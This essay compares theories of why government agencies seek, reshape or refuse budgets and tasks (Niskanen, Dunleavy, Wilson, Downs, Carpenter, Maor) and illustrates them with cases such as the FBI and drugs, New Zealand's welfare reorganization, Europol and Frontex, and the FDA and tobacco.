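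A budget increase benefits people throughout an agency, whether or not they helped to win it, so each official has a reason to leave the effort to others. Economists call this a *collective-action problem*. Junior staff may gain the most, through more secure jobs and more chances of promotion, but they have little influence over the budget. Senior officials have that influence, but they already have good jobs and would have to do most of the arguing.

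Dunleavy also argued that officials benefit more from some dollars in a budget than from others. He distinguished four budgets, each including the one before it. Shaw defines them in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, and the table applies those definitions to an invented water safety agency.

| Budget | What it adds | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The agency's own staff, offices and running costs | $50 million | $50 million |
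| Bureau | Payments to private firms and individuals | $150 million | $200 million |
| Program | Money that other public bodies spend on the agency's behalf | $600 million | $800 million |
| Super-program | Other bodies' own money, where the agency controls how they spend it | $400 million | $1,200 million |

If Congress gives this agency another $300 million to pass on to the states, its program budget rises by more than a third. But its senior officials may get only a few more staff and a lot more paperwork. They have more to gain from a larger core budget, and sometimes from contracts that give them influence over private firms.

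The mix of budgets depends on the type of agency. A *delivery agency*, such as a prison service, does the work itself, so its core budget makes up most of its total budget. A *transfer agency* pays benefits to people or firms, and a *contracts agency* hires companies to do the work, so both have large bureau budgets. A *control agency* mainly funds other public bodies, which gives it a large program budget. A *regulatory agency* can be small even if its rules are expensive, because the companies it regulates pay most of the cost. Niskanen's assumption is most plausible for delivery agencies, where extra money brings extra staff.

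According to Dunleavy, senior officials care most about the kind of work they do. They want varied, high-status work in small groups of well-qualified colleagues, close to political leaders, and would rather advise on policy than manage routine operations. They therefore try to reshape their agency rather than expand it. They may reorganize it, compete with other agencies for interesting work, or move troublesome operations to a separate body or a contractor. They may even accept a large budget cut if it removes work they dislike.

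### Which parts of a new risk would bureau-shapers want?

If Dunleavy is right, senior officials will want the work on a new risk that involves advice and strategy. In the invented case of the exploding home batteries, the Energy Department's leaders would want to write a national battery strategy and brief the president on it. They would not want to run a complaint hotline or employ hundreds of inspectors, even with full funding. They might prefer a $2 million policy office to a $200 million inspection program.

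They would also have reason to hand off work that exposes them to liability. An office that handles thousands of cases a year will eventually make a serious mistake, and its head may have to explain it. If a state agency or contractor handles the cases, the officials can keep control of the policy while someone else deals with most of the errors.

This preference does not depend on whether a risk is bounded or open-ended. Inspecting batteries is a bounded task but a routine one, so bureau-shaping officials would try to pass it on. Writing a strategy for an open-ended risk is interesting work that brings regular contact with political leaders. These officials might be happy to advise on such a risk for years, as long as nobody expected them to control it. An agency could therefore be prominent in discussions of a risk but have no staff who can act on it.

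### Do officials seek and benefit from larger budgets?

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects studies of Niskanen's theory from a conference in Montreal, covering officials' careers, voting, political attitudes and effects on spending. Weimer calls the results of the first two decades of tests mixed. Shaw is more negative and says that studies had not confirmed the prediction that departments' staff and budgets grow over time.

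In the same volume, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991) cites the economist Thomas Borcherding, who tried to explain the growth of government using changes in income, wealth and population. Borcherding concluded that greater public demand accounted for only about half of that growth. Budget-seeking officials could be responsible for some of the rest, but so could politicians and interest groups. Niskanen conceded that no available test clearly separated the effects of politicians from those of agencies.

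Johnson and Libecap (1989) tested Niskanen's assumption that officials benefit from their agency's growth. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* used a random sample of federal white-collar employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries. Civil service rules protected most employees from changes in their agency's budget. This is good evidence against the salary motive in Niskanen's model, although officials might still want growth for power or prestige. The sample also covered white-collar staff in general, while the model is mainly about the people at the top.

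Senior officials also do not seem to want more government spending in general. Government Executive (2002) reported on a 1996 survey by the political scientist Julie Dolan, who asked senior federal executives about spending on 15 government programs. The executives were more frugal than the public on all but two, the environment and foreign aid. 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, but fewer than 10 percent of the executives did. However, an executive could oppose more spending on Social Security and still want a bigger budget for their own agency, so these figures are only weak evidence against Niskanen.

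*From Maximizing to Minimizing* (Arapis and Bowling 2020) examined the budgets that state officials across the United States wanted for their own agencies. As the title suggests, some wanted to maximize their budgets and others to minimize them. Budget-maximizing is therefore better understood as one common attitude among several than as a general rule.

### Did officials shape Britain's Next Steps agencies?

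The best-known test of Dunleavy's model concerns Next Steps, a British reform that began in 1988. Margaret Thatcher's government moved operational work from the central departments to separate agencies with their own chief executives. This looked like what bureau-shaping officials would want, since it could free them to concentrate on policy.

Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, derived three claims from Dunleavy's model and checked them against interviews with 77 senior officials from four departments, 26 of them still serving. The claims were that senior officials prefer policy work to management, that they encouraged the reform, and that the reform gave them more time for policy.

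The interviews gave little support to any of these claims. Some officials preferred policy work, but others liked management or wanted a mixture. Many rejected the distinction, because much of a top official's job is managing other people's policy work. Most of the pressure for the reform had come from politicians. Peter Kemp, who ran the program with Thatcher's backing, recalled that the civil service had received the plan with "a dull thud". Some Home Office officials opposed making the Prison Service a separate agency, because they considered prisons central to the department's work.

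The effects on officials' work were also the opposite of what the model predicts. More than 80 percent of the interviewees thought that the reform had increased the management role of permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head departments. None thought that it had increased their policy role. One permanent secretary said that policy work fell from about half of his time to less than 30 percent after the reform, and he welcomed the change.

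This evidence does not decisively refute Dunleavy. The interviews took place about a decade after the reform began, and officials may have misremembered or misrepresented their motives. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that officials could have wrongly expected the reform to bring them more policy work. Kemp was a senior civil servant, so the reform did not come from politicians alone. An earlier study of the Department of Social Security by Oliver James was more favorable to Dunleavy. According to Shaw, it found that senior officials' wish to spend more time on policy was a key factor in the reforms.

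### Two departments in New Zealand

Shaw's own study allows a closer comparison because it follows two departments through the same reform. In 1996 New Zealand's new coalition government decided to combine welfare payments and employment services. The Department of Social Welfare paid the benefits and the Department of Labour ran the employment service, so both stood to lose a large part of their work. Shaw interviewed 22 ministers and officials and compared the departments' budgets before and after.

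Social Welfare behaved almost exactly as Dunleavy would predict. Its leaders had wanted for years to get rid of its operations, and they argued strongly for combining the services. The benefits service moved to a new department in 1998, and the child protection service left a year later. Social Welfare employed 5,980 people in June 1997, while the policy ministry that replaced it had fewer than 200 and a much smaller budget, most of which was core budget. Niskanen's original model cannot easily explain why a department's leaders would work so hard to give up nearly all of its money and staff.

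The Department of Labour fought to keep its employment service. Its leaders believed that their policy advice would be worse without information from the people who dealt with job seekers. They lost, and the department gave up 1,294 of its 2,196 staff. Niskanen would expect a department to resist losing more than half its staff, so this case alone cannot show whether the officials cared more about the information or the budget. Either way, their resistance does not fit Dunleavy's model. Even after the change, the department's policy unit had only 52 people.

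Ministers limited what either department could achieve. Social Welfare's officials conceded that they probably could not have carried out their plan without the coalition agreement. Both departments wanted the new combined service to be an independent body, but the cabinet made it a government department. In 2001 a new government announced that this department would merge with the policy ministry, apparently without asking officials for advice. The merger reunited welfare policy with operations and undid what Social Welfare's leaders had worked for.

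### Where both models fail

Dunleavy's model does better on these tests than Niskanen's original one. It can explain why some senior officials give up large budgets, and it correctly distinguishes $1 million for expert staff from $1 million for benefit payments. Niskanen's revised model avoids some of the original's problems, but it depends on a surplus that researchers can rarely measure. The original model is still useful for predicting that agencies will resist unfunded work, and it may be fairly accurate where officials spend their whole careers in one agency.

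Both models give too little weight to elected leaders. Niskanen at first treated the sponsor as passive, and Dunleavy said little about how ministers limit what officials can do. An agency's leaders may want to take on responsibility for a new risk or give one up, but the president or Congress may decide otherwise.

Both also assume that senior officials want much the same things. Bach (2021), in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, reviewed research on the origins of officials' policy proposals and found limited evidence that they come from individual self-interest. He considered an agency's specialized work and its defense of its own territory more plausible sources. The New Zealand departments worked under the same government and broadly similar civil service rules, yet Social Welfare wanted to hand over its operations and Labour did not. To predict this, an analyst would have needed to know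 that Labour's leaders saw running an employment service as part of giving good advice, while Social Welfare's leaders saw paying benefits as a distraction from giving it.

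## Why would an agency refuse a task and its budget?

James Q. Wilson argued that the people who run an agency usually care more about autonomy than size. An autonomous agency works without rivals for its tasks or close outside direction. Wilson held this view by 1978, when he published *The Investigators*, a study of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* quotes his claim that autonomy is the "dominant motive of public executives", ahead of larger budgets, new powers or more staff. He developed the idea in *Bureaucracy* (1989).

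The theory could explain why the two New Zealand departments wanted such different things.

### From a shared mission to a preference for autonomy

Wilson's argument starts from the premise that most agencies' official goals are vague. davekasten gives the example "Promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States". Staff can't work out their daily tasks from such a goal, so they settle on them based on their training, earlier jobs, colleagues' expectations and the immediate problems they face.

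An agency's staff may come to share a view of its central task and to value that task. This shared view is the agency's *mission*. It helps managers because people who believe in their work need less supervision and care about more than their pay. It also gives staff a reason to resist work that does not fit the mission.

Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, summarizes how Wilson divides an agency into three groups. Operators carry out its critical tasks, managers coordinate the operators, and executives maintain its resources and defend it against outside challenges. Executives can reorganize an agency much more easily than they can change its critical tasks. In the 1970s, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers adopted environmental goals, created new units and let citizens take part in its decisions. But a 1979 study by Daniel Mazmanian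 and Jeanne Nienaber found that its critical task, developing and maintaining water resources, had not changed.

Rivals and unfamiliar tasks both make an executive's job harder. If another agency does similar work, Congress can compare the two and move money between them. An unfamiliar task may require staff who do not share the agency's mission, and it usually brings more oversight. Ellison points out that new responsibilities almost always bring interest groups and legislators the agency has to satisfy.

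Wilson concluded that executives will often give up growth to protect their autonomy. He thought they would gladly take a larger budget for their agency's existing work. His theory differs from Niskanen's when the money comes with rivals, closer supervision or unfamiliar work. According to davekasten, Wilson's examples include military services that accepted lower budgets in exchange for less Pentagon oversight.

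The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a new task can bring allies as well as critics, and a large agency may be harder to attack than a small one. An executive who wants autonomy could therefore have good reason to expand.

### Wilson's advice on turf

Wilson's chapter on turf contains six pieces of advice for executives who want to protect their autonomy:

1. Seek tasks that nobody else performs. Congress cannot easily compare an agency with a rival that does not exist.
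2. Fight organizations that try to perform your tasks. The FBI, for example, treated the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the US intelligence agency of the Second World War, as a rival.
3. Avoid tasks that are far from the heart of your mission. They need people with other skills and values, who may later compete with the existing staff for money and promotion.
4. Be wary of joint ventures. Partners share the credit, and each has to put up with some of the other's methods.
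5. Avoid tasks that divide your constituencies or turn them against you. If both shops and consumer groups support the invented Products Bureau, it would not want to decide which of them pays for battery fires.
6. Avoid *learned vulnerabilities*, meaning kinds of work that have gotten the agency into trouble before. An agency that once had a scandal over a paid informant might stay away from any task that requires informants.

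These rules can conflict. Under the first rule, an agency has reason to claim a danger that no agency handles, but that danger may be far from every agency's mission. If a rival claims it, the second rule may seem to require an agency to fight for work that it should avoid under the third.

Taking on an open-ended risk is likely to break several of Wilson's rules. The work usually requires cooperation with other agencies and affects groups with opposing interests, and a failure would leave the agency with a new vulnerability. Taking on a bounded part of the same risk may break none of the rules if the work resembles what the agency already does and nobody else is doing it. Wilson's advice therefore gives executives a reason to claim only that part.

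### The FBI and narcotics under Hoover

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 to 1972 and kept it out of drug enforcement. From 1930, that work belonged to the Treasury's Bureau of Narcotics and then to its successors.

In davekasten's account of Wilson, one reason the FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations was that it could not "solve" drug trafficking as it could solve a kidnapping. A kidnapping case ends when agents find the victim and arrest the kidnapper, but when they arrest a drug dealer, another may take over the same corner within a week.

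The other reason was the risk of corruption. Narcotics agents often pose as buyers, which means handling cash and drugs and spending time with criminals. Kirkus Reviews' *The Investigators*, a review of Wilson's 1978 book, mentions that Hoover wanted to keep his agents away from temptation. The FBI mostly investigated crimes after they had happened, whereas undercover drug agents often set up the purchase themselves. According to The Mob Museum's *Bureau of Narcotics Commissioner Harry Anslinger led America’s crusade against drugs*, Anslinger let his agents play by the same rules as their adversaries, while Hoover insisted that his follow strict protocol and fit a particular image.

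The first reason is the clearest example so far of an agency avoiding a risk because it was open-ended. But Hoover would have had to worry about bribery even if drug cases had been easy to finish, and it is hard to tell which reason mattered more.

Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration made a similar choice within their agency's work. davekasten reports that they concentrated on clear-cut violations of safety rules, which were easy to write up. They gave less attention to health hazards, which had more serious consequences, because these were harder to measure.

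### Food stamps and disability benefits

In Wilson's most striking case, the Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up about two thirds of its budget. The Food Stamp Act of 1964 had put the department in charge of helping poor households buy food.

Wilson argues that the Department of Agriculture did not want food stamps because they did not fit its mission. Its staff saw their work as serving farmers, and food stamps were a form of welfare. The program also exposed the department to fights over welfare policy that had little to do with farming.

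The case is good evidence against Niskanen's original model but weaker evidence for Wilson's. Most of the money went to households, and state and local offices dealt with applicants, so the program brought the department's leaders few staff relative to its budget. Dunleavy's model could therefore explain the offer equally well. davekasten's short retelling also leaves out who made the offer and when, so it is hard to judge how widely the department's leaders supported it. The offer failed, and the department was still running the program decades later.

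The Social Security Administration had trouble with disability benefits, a task it could not refuse. Its original job was to send checks to people who had reached retirement age. Its staff could establish age and earnings from records and see whether the checks went out on time. They liked the work so much that, according to davekasten, they cheered when the agency extended its hours to nights and weekends.

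Congress created disability insurance in 1956, at first for workers aged 50 to 64, and funded it with its own payroll tax. But the agency now had to judge whether applicants were too ill or injured to work, and turn some of them away. Two doctors might disagree about the same back injury. In Wilson's account, staff hated the change, morale collapsed, and the agency missed deadlines and clashed constantly with Congress.

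This case shows that full funding may not be enough to make staff do a task well. It does not show that the agency's leaders would have refused the task, because it was assigned to them. Each claim ended in a decision, so the task was not open-ended in the way that work on drug trafficking was. Staff found it difficult because nobody could easily show that the decision was right.

### Downs's map of territory

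In his 1967 book *Inside Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs divided an agency's territory into zones according to how much influence the agency has in each. The examples below use the Products Bureau, an invented agency.

| Zone | The agency's influence | Example for the Products Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Heartland | It alone decides policy | Recalls of faulty toasters |
| Interior fringe | It dominates, but others have some influence | Fire warnings on electric blankets |
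| No-man's-land | Several agencies have some influence and none dominates | Exploding home batteries |
| Periphery | Another agency dominates, but it has some influence | Wiring rules for new houses |
| Alien territory | It has none | Military explosives |

Most new risks probably start in no-man's-land. An agency at the edge of one may get involved to extend its own territory, or because it fears that a rival established there will move into its interior fringe next. That fear might lead it to object to another agency's claim even if it doesn't want the task itself. Agencies could then have several disputes at the edges of a risk while none of them takes charge of the middle.

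Downs and Wilson would disagree about how hard agencies compete for responsibility for new risks. Ellison classes Downs among the theorists who think that agencies continually seek more money, staff and responsibilities. On that view, many agencies should quickly try to claim a risk that no agency yet handles. Wilson would expect claims only from agencies whose mission fits the task, so an important risk could remain unclaimed even if it came with a budget.

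A risk might also be alien territory to every agency, in which case none would have much to defend and a newcomer would face little resistance at first. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, cite an example from a 2012 study by William Adler. In the early nineteenth century, the Army's Corps of Topographical Engineers gained considerable autonomy in the American West, partly because few other institutions operated there. It lost that autonomy when the political situation changed.

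### What counts as autonomy?

Wilson's theory is hard to test partly because scholars do not agree on what autonomy is. Caughey and colleagues find three main approaches:

- Scholars who use formal models define autonomy as an agency's ability to carry out policies that elected officials dislike, without those officials stopping or punishing it.
- Historians of particular agencies, above all Daniel Carpenter, include an agency's ability to change what politicians want.
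- European scholars of public administration treat autonomy as several separate things, such as freedom over management, finances and structure.

An agency can have a lot of autonomy under one definition and little under another. The US Reclamation Service, created in 1902, could develop water supplies for irrigation but had no authority over flood control. The service could be highly autonomous under Wilson's 1989 definition, which Ellison adopts, because its narrow jurisdiction was undisputed. A scholar who defined autonomy by an agency's range of choices might call it tightly constrained.

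Autonomy is also hard to observe. If Congress never overrules an agency, the agency may be free to do as it likes, or it may be doing exactly what Congress wants. Caughey and colleagues note that the two cases look the same from outside.

These problems matter for predicting who will take on a new risk. Sole charge of a prominent danger would free an agency from rivals, but it might bring weekly calls from the White House. An analyst could therefore say that the agency accepted the task to gain autonomy or refused it to keep autonomy. Wilson's definition includes freedom from both rivals and supervision, but it does not specify how executives trade one for the other.

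Ellison lists "avoiding unwanted functions" among the behaviors that indicate autonomy. An analyst who uses refusals to measure autonomy cannot also explain them by the desire for autonomy, because that would be circular.

### How did the FBI come to investigate drugs?

Wilson selected his cases, and he did not count the funded tasks that agencies had accepted. His examples show that agencies sometimes turn down money, but not that they usually do. He also advised FBI director Clarence Kelley in the 1970s, which gave him unusual access to the FBI but may have led him to see other agencies as more like it than they were.

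Smithsonian Magazine's *Has the FBI Ever Been Divorced From Politics?* reports that the FBI grew from 441 agents when Hoover took over to almost 5,000 by the end of the Second World War. The FBI gained size and independence together, so its general history cannot show which its leaders valued more. On narcotics, the two aims seemed to conflict, so that case is more informative.

On January 21, 1982, almost ten years after Hoover's death, the attorney general gave the FBI authority over federal drug crimes alongside the DEA. The President's Commission on Organized Crime's *Drug Abuse, Drug Trafficking, & Organized Crime* (1986) calls this a major policy shift and notes that a committee had recommended it. Before the change, the FBI had only a few specific drug investigations under way. By March 1983 it was involved in more than 1,200, according to the summary of the attorney general's speech,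 *Remarks of William French Smith on March 21, 1983* (Smith, 1983).

*Coordination Between DEA and the FBI* (1990), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, shows how far the FBI had moved into drug enforcement. In June 1989, about one in six FBI agents was investigating drug crimes. FBI officials told the auditors that the FBI was the logical choice if the country were to have only one federal drug agency.

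This is evidence against the view that drugs were permanently outside the FBI's mission. It fits Wilson's argument better, because the FBI had changed the task to resemble its older work. Under a strategy adopted in 1986, it went after large trafficking organizations and tried to arrest all their leaders and key members at once. It measured success by the number of organizations it had dismantled. The strategy turned part of the open-ended fight against drugs into separate cases that the FBI could finish.

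The FBI officials' wish to be the only drug agency fits several theories. Becoming the only one would have removed a rival, as Wilson would expect, but it would also have brought more money and staff. The original decision is ambiguous evidence too, since the attorney general imposed it.

The evidence on joint ventures supports Wilson better. In 1982, GAO described an internal FBI evaluation that found formal joint operations with the DEA ineffective because the agencies' investigative methods were too different, although one task force, in Los Angeles, had succeeded. Starting in 1984, a committee from both agencies undertook 56 projects to integrate their work, but officials considered only nine successfully implemented. A later plan for joint investigations in six cities worked well in Chicago and Houston, but the Los Angeles offices dropped out over personality conflicts and disagreements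 about strategy. Officials of both agencies told GAO that informal cooperation generally worked better. The 1982 order had also required the DEA's head to report through the FBI's director, but this never happened.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, politicians wanted the FBI to become mainly a counterterrorism agency. Roberts (2009), in *How Security Agencies Control Change*, found that the bureau resisted changing that much. Its intelligence staff grew only from 1,013 in fiscal 2001 to 1,164 in early 2004. This supports Wilson, but the FBI also sought some new work. An official commission on US intelligence complained in *Intelligence at Home* that the bureau's ambitions had led it into "unnecessary new turf battles with the CIA".

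### What would count against Wilson?

A fair test would begin with a list of funded tasks offered to agencies, including the ones they accepted. As in a test of Halperin's idea of essence, researchers would have to establish each agency's mission beforehand. They would also record whether each task came with rivals or closer supervision.

Wilson would be wrong if executives commonly and freely chose well-funded tasks that were far from the mission and reduced their autonomy. It would also count against him if they often refused tasks that were close to the mission, fully funded, and free of rivals and extra supervision. Cases in which a task brings both money and autonomy can't distinguish Wilson's theory from Niskanen's, because both would expect the agency to accept.

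### Do new threats need new agencies?

davekasten, who has worked as a consultant to government agencies, draws a practical lesson from Wilson. He used to think that a government facing a new threat should move fast and use the capabilities it already had. But if an existing agency will resist the work even with unlimited money, it may be better to create an agency whose staff want to do it. "Possible future threats from superintelligent computer programs" is one of his examples of a job that may not suit any existing agency's culture. His models are the OSS and its British counterpart, the Special Operations Executive, which he describes as frantic and full of energy, and which made plenty of mistakes.

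A new agency could build its mission around the risk and hire people who care about it. It would avoid the Social Security Administration's problem of asking staff who loved one job to do another. However, the risk would still be open-ended, and the agency's staff might drift toward the parts they could measure, as the safety inspectors did.

The main objection is that new agencies start without allies or money. Downs wrote that no bureau survives unless it can keep showing its worth to "some group with influence over the resources to keep it alive". An old agency has spent decades building such support, while a new one may have only the officials who created it. Existing agencies would also have reason to fight it if its work overlapped with theirs. The American and British governments, for example, closed both wartime organizations within a year of the war's end.

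Congress may not create the agency. Caughey and colleagues observe that starting an agency from scratch is costly and uncertain, so legislators often give new tasks to existing ones. davekasten accepts this objection and admits he has no theory of how to persuade Congress. His proposal is therefore most plausible when a threat already worries powerful people, who could protect a new agency until it has its own supporters.

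## How does reputation affect which problems an agency takes on?

Wilson explained why executives guard their agency's autonomy. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2001) argued that agencies get autonomy when politicians let them do what they want, which happens when several different audiences believe that an agency does something valuable that no one else can do.

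An audience is any group whose opinion matters to the agency, such as a congressional committee, a regulated industry, the press or a profession. An agency's *organizational reputation* is what these audiences believe about its competence, integrity and distinct role. Carpenter thought that support from different parties, regions and interests was important because it keeps any single politician or lobby from controlling the agency.

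Carpenter's definition of autonomy is more demanding than Wilson's. He considers an agency autonomous when politicians and interest groups go along with its actions even though they would have preferred something else.

### How Agriculture won the national forests

In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Agriculture Department, persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had fought the transfer and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud" two years earlier. Pinchot publicized the bureau's expertise in forestry until much of the press accepted that it had no equal. He also assembled supporters who had little else in common, including women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers' organizations. Once he had the forests, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress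 had not envisaged in the 1905 law, and it did little to stop him.

A year later Harvey Wiley, who ran the department's Chemistry Bureau, won a twenty-year campaign for a national food and drug law with the support of more than a hundred organizations.

The Post Office had a good reputation among moral reformers because it kept pornography and lotteries out of the mail, and its officials pressed Congress for more power to do so. The officials also wanted to deliver mail to farms, run savings banks and carry parcels. Congress at first objected to the cost because the department was running a large deficit. It agreed after officials reduced the deficit and won over farmers, reformers and business groups.

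The Interior Department seemed better placed than either because it managed huge areas of public land and paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state. But congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organization largely dictated its pension work. In 1902 Congress gave the department more than $100 million to spend on irrigation at its own discretion. By Carpenter's account, its Reclamation Service squandered the money within about a decade, and Congress then put every project under outside review.

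Carpenter compared these three departments because size, scientific staff and legal authority don't explain which ones succeeded. Agriculture and the Post Office both succeeded, but Agriculture was one of the smallest departments and employed many scientists, while the Post Office was far larger and employed few. Interior had plenty of legal authority and still lost control of the forests.

Reputation is harder to separate from competence. Carpenter himself says that strong reputations depended on real ability, so politicians may have given departments work because they did it well, not because of their reputations. Some of the Post Office's ability also came from outside the department. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) used records from more than 2,300 cities and found that civil service reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity. Members of Congress also had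 their own reasons to support rural delivery, since voters liked it.

Caughey and colleagues worry that Carpenter's definition confuses autonomy with its causes, because it treats unique abilities and broad support as necessary conditions for autonomy. They add that reputations are fragile, citing a study of FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

### The four dimensions of reputation

Carpenter developed the theory further in *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 book on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a prescription drug before anyone can sell it in the United States. In a 2007 outline of the book, Carpenter notes that the FDA has fewer resources than most agencies, but that its veto gives it great influence over drug companies and medical research. Its reputation as a protector among patients and a police officer among companies adds to that influence.

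The book divides reputation into four dimensions. The failures in the table are invented.

| Dimension | What audiences judge | Example of a failure at the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether the agency does its job effectively | A useful drug reaches patients years late |
| Morality | Whether it is honest and protects people | Officials hide evidence of side effects |
| Procedure | Whether it follows the proper rules | Officials skip a step that the law requires |
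| Technical skill | Whether its expertise is sound | Reviewers misread a clinical trial |

An agency's reputation can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. Maor (2016), in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*, stresses that an agency has a reputation *for* something, such as protecting public health, and that each audience decides which dimension matters most to it. Improving an agency's reputation on one dimension can damage it on another. If the FDA approves a drug early, patients waiting for it may praise the agency's performance, while scientists may doubt its technical judgment.

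### When should an agency claim a problem?

Carpenter's theory implies that an agency should claim a problem if working on it would display a strength that sets the agency apart, and decline one if failure would cast doubt on that strength. NIST is known mainly for technical skill, so it would gain more from measuring a new risk than from policing companies.

Staying out can also be costly if people already expect the agency to act. Suppose an agency's leaders think that a visible success on a new risk would add 10 points to its reputation, a visible failure would cost 40, and staying out would cost 5. If *p* is the chance of success, they should claim the risk when:

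10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > −5

This is true when *p* is above 0.7. If a newspaper campaign raises the loss from staying out to 25, the agency should claim the risk when *p* is above 0.3. The campaign may change the agency's best choice without changing the danger or the agency's abilities.

In this example, a failure hurts the agency much more than a success helps it. This imbalance is central to theories of blame avoidance. It matters most for open-ended risks, where an agency may never have a success to show but could fail in any year.

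The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, tried to give up a task it was doing badly. In 1920 Congress told it to plan how the country's railroads should merge. The commission asked Congress to take the job away in 1926, 1927 and 1928, and did not adopt a plan until 1929. It may have been protecting its reputation, but a commission that cared nothing for its reputation might also have wanted to escape a job it could not do.

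### Maor's study of FDA claims

The political scientist Moshe Maor applied the theory to new technologies. Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, proposed that a regulator is most likely to announce that it has authority over a technology when its reputation is at stake. He expected this in two situations:

- The regulator learns that the technology could do more serious harm than it had thought.
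- A rival regulator tries to establish its own authority, or fails to do so when it is officially required to.

A rival's failure would have the same effect as a rival's claim, probably because a gap in protection reflects badly on the agency that people regard as their protector, even if the gap was formally someone else's responsibility.

Maor traced the events that led the FDA to claim authority over gene therapy, complex laboratory tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning, and found that they supported his model. But because the FDA claimed authority in all four cases, the study can't show how often the agency stayed out under the same conditions.

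The FDA's handling of laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, also shows that an agency can claim authority over a problem without doing much to regulate it. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank critical of the FDA, points out that the agency asserted authority over these tests for 31 years before it proposed a formal rule. During that time it generally chose not to enforce its requirements. This kept open the option of regulating the tests later, without the work of reviewing thousands of them. In 2025 the courts held that the FDA had no authority over traditional tests of this kind, according to the trade article *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software*.

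### Why did police resist Europol while border guards welcomed Frontex?

Reputation may also affect whether agencies are willing to share a problem. Madalina Busuioc studied two European Union agencies that work in areas governments guard closely. Both depend on help from national authorities but cannot force them to cooperate. Europol, set up in 1995, collects and analyzes information about serious crime. Frontex, set up in 2004, coordinates operations at the EU's external borders.

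*Friend or Foe?* compares Europol and Frontex, which Busuioc chose because they were so similar yet had such different experiences. She used documents, earlier studies and 21 interviews with people who worked in or with the agencies, including five current or former directors and deputy directors. National police were reluctant to give Europol information or join its investigations, while border authorities supplied Frontex with information, staff and equipment.

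Busuioc argues that police officers build their reputations by solving cases at home. If they give Europol a list of names and telephone numbers, Europol may solve the case and take the credit. The police did cooperate across borders when it suited them, but a British parliamentary report found that up to 80 percent of the information exchanged between national liaison offices bypassed Europol's formal systems.

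Border guards had more to gain from cooperation and less to lose. Most EU countries no longer check people at their shared borders, so someone who crosses into Greece undetected can travel on to Sweden. A border authority that helps Greece also protects its own reputation for competence. At the time of the study, Frontex did not compete with national authorities for credit, because its operations used guards borrowed from other countries and the host country stayed in charge.

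Busuioc concludes from these cases that agencies cooperate when doing so helps them do their core work without threatening their unique role. They defend their turf when a partner could replace them or take credit for their work, and they tend to avoid joint work that is far from their core tasks.

Much of the evidence about the police came from people at Europol, who may have preferred to blame poor cooperation on professional jealousy rather than on doubts about Europol. Some officers also feared that sharing information would expose undercover operations. The evidence from Frontex is more persuasive because it includes a change within one agency. National officials who had welcomed Frontex's help objected when the EU considered giving it its own border guards, and one predicted the same tension as with Europol. Frontex has since acquired its own uniformed officers, so researchers can check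 whether cooperation got worse.

### The FDA and tobacco

For most of the twentieth century, the FDA maintained that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. The 1938 law on food and drugs covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and FDA officials judged a company's intentions mainly by its marketing claims. In the 1950s the agency won court cases against one brand of cigarettes sold as protection against respiratory disease and another sold as a slimming aid. It had taken on a limited part of the problem, false health claims, without trying to regulate smoking itself.

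In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes as drugs. The agency refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980.

The theory offers a plausible reason. The FDA was known for keeping unsafe drugs off the market, and no cigarette could pass its tests. Regulating cigarettes would have forced it to either ban a product that tens of millions of Americans used or appear to approve one that killed many of them. But its officials may also have sincerely believed that the law did not cover cigarettes, and tobacco had powerful defenders in Congress.

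David Kessler, who became commissioner in 1990, reversed the policy. FDA investigators gathered evidence that companies controlled the nicotine in cigarettes, which suggested that the companies intended their product to affect the body. In 1996 the agency issued a rule that treated nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. The rule prohibited sales to people under 18 and restricted vending machines and advertising that might attract them, but it did not ban cigarettes.

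Kessler called smoking a "pediatric disease". Protecting children suited the FDA's reputation, and the agency could measure progress by the number of teenagers who smoked. The rule also gave the agency a narrower task than ending the harm from smoking. Maor's first condition partly fits. The FDA had new information, but that information was more about the companies' intentions than about the harm, which was already well known. Kessler also had President Clinton's support, which earlier commissioners had lacked.

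The Supreme Court struck down the rule in March 2000 by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if the law did cover cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, which Congress clearly had not wanted. It also treated the agency's years of avoiding the problem as evidence against its claim, noting that Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 while the FDA repeatedly denied that it had authority.

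Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. The new law let the agency judge tobacco rules by their effect on public health, so it no longer had to fit cigarettes into a system designed for safe and effective drugs. Fees from tobacco companies would pay for the work. The law also prohibited the agency from banning all cigarettes or requiring them to be nicotine-free. These terms removed much of the earlier danger to the FDA's reputation, because nobody could expect the agency to make cigarettes safe or abolish them.

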